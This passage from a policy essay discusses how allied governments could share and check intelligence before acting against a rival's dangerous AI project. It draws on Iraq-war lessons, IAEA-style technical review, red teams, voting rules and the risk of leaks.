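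Allies also need to see the raw evidence behind each other's conclusions, because a summary alone doesn't show whether it rests on ten informants or one. Agencies will resist naming their spies, for good reason, but allies could agree on one code number for each source. Two governments could then discover they were quoting the same person without learning who it was. This wouldn't reveal whether the person was lying, but it would keep the governments from counting one person's lie as several independent reports.

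Governments could refer technical questions to a body that has no vote on whether to use force. The IAEA played roughly this role before the Iraq war. It correctly assessed what the tubes were suitable for and whether the uranium documents were genuine, but it had no power to start or stop the invasion. Its inspectors had less reason than a government to fit their answers to a policy. An AI equivalent could estimate a training run's size or test a captured model, and leave governments to decide what risks to accept.

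Finding independent experts would be harder than it was for nuclear physics, because many of the people who best understand the leading AI systems work for the companies that develop them or own shares in those companies, and so might gain from a finding that a foreign competitor was dangerous. Separating technical findings from decisions about force also has limits, because a technical body may know what its report will lead to. Israel bombed Iran the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations.

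Finally, a devil's-advocate group can argue that the project is harmless, as Davis and Persbo recommend. But people discount dissent when they know it is an assignment, and Friedman and Zeckhauser say they should do so with the red team's probability. A dissenter therefore helps more by finding facts than by giving a lower probability. Before the Iraq war, a red team ordered to prove that the tubes were for rockets could have looked up the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket, which anyone could have checked, whatever they thought of the team's motives.

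Sincere dissent is more useful than dissent assigned to a devil's advocate, but decision-makers still have to read it. In 2002 the State Department recorded its disagreement about Iraq's nuclear programme in the US intelligence estimate, and it made little difference. A coalition could require its leaders to answer the strongest dissent in writing before they vote. Their answer might be poor, but it would show that they had seen the objection.

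### Delay and leaks

All of this takes time, which the rival might use to disperse its chips. In the earlier example of a project that was 50% likely to be dangerous, attacking at once had a 90% chance of success and an expected net benefit of 25. If the five states took a majority vote first, the benefit would rise to about 33, assuming the chance of success stayed at 90%. The vote would still be worthwhile if the delay lowered that chance, as long as it remained at least 73%. If the states had to agree unanimously and each voted honestly, the benefit would be only about 11, even with no delay, because they would miss so many real threats.

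These figures depend on the 50% starting point. If only 2% of such projects were dangerous, attacking at once would do far more harm than good, and a review under either rule would be better. Review matters most when a coalition is watching many projects that are probably harmless.

Every additional government also makes a leak more likely. If each has a 5% chance of leaking the secret during the review, the chance that at least one does is about 23% with five governments and 54% with fifteen. A leak could get an informant killed or give the target time to hide its chips. But small groups can keep secrets. Israel and the United States shared their evidence about the Syrian reactor for months, and Syria still had no warning of the strike.

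Sharing evidence is much harder in the Security Council, because a rival with a seat could learn how other states had monitored it. A coalition might show the raw intelligence to a few trusted members and a technical team, who would report only their findings to the rest. That would reduce leaks, but the remaining members would again be basing their votes on a single source.

A leak does less harm when the proposed response is an inspection or a demand for an explanation, because the target learns of these anyway and may even stop what it was doing. Secrecy matters most for a surprise attack, where a mistaken majority would also do the most damage. Governments could do some of the slow work before any crisis, by agreeing on definitions, testing their analysts on past cases and choosing the technical team, so that they can spend the days available on the evidence instead of arguing about what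 AGI means.
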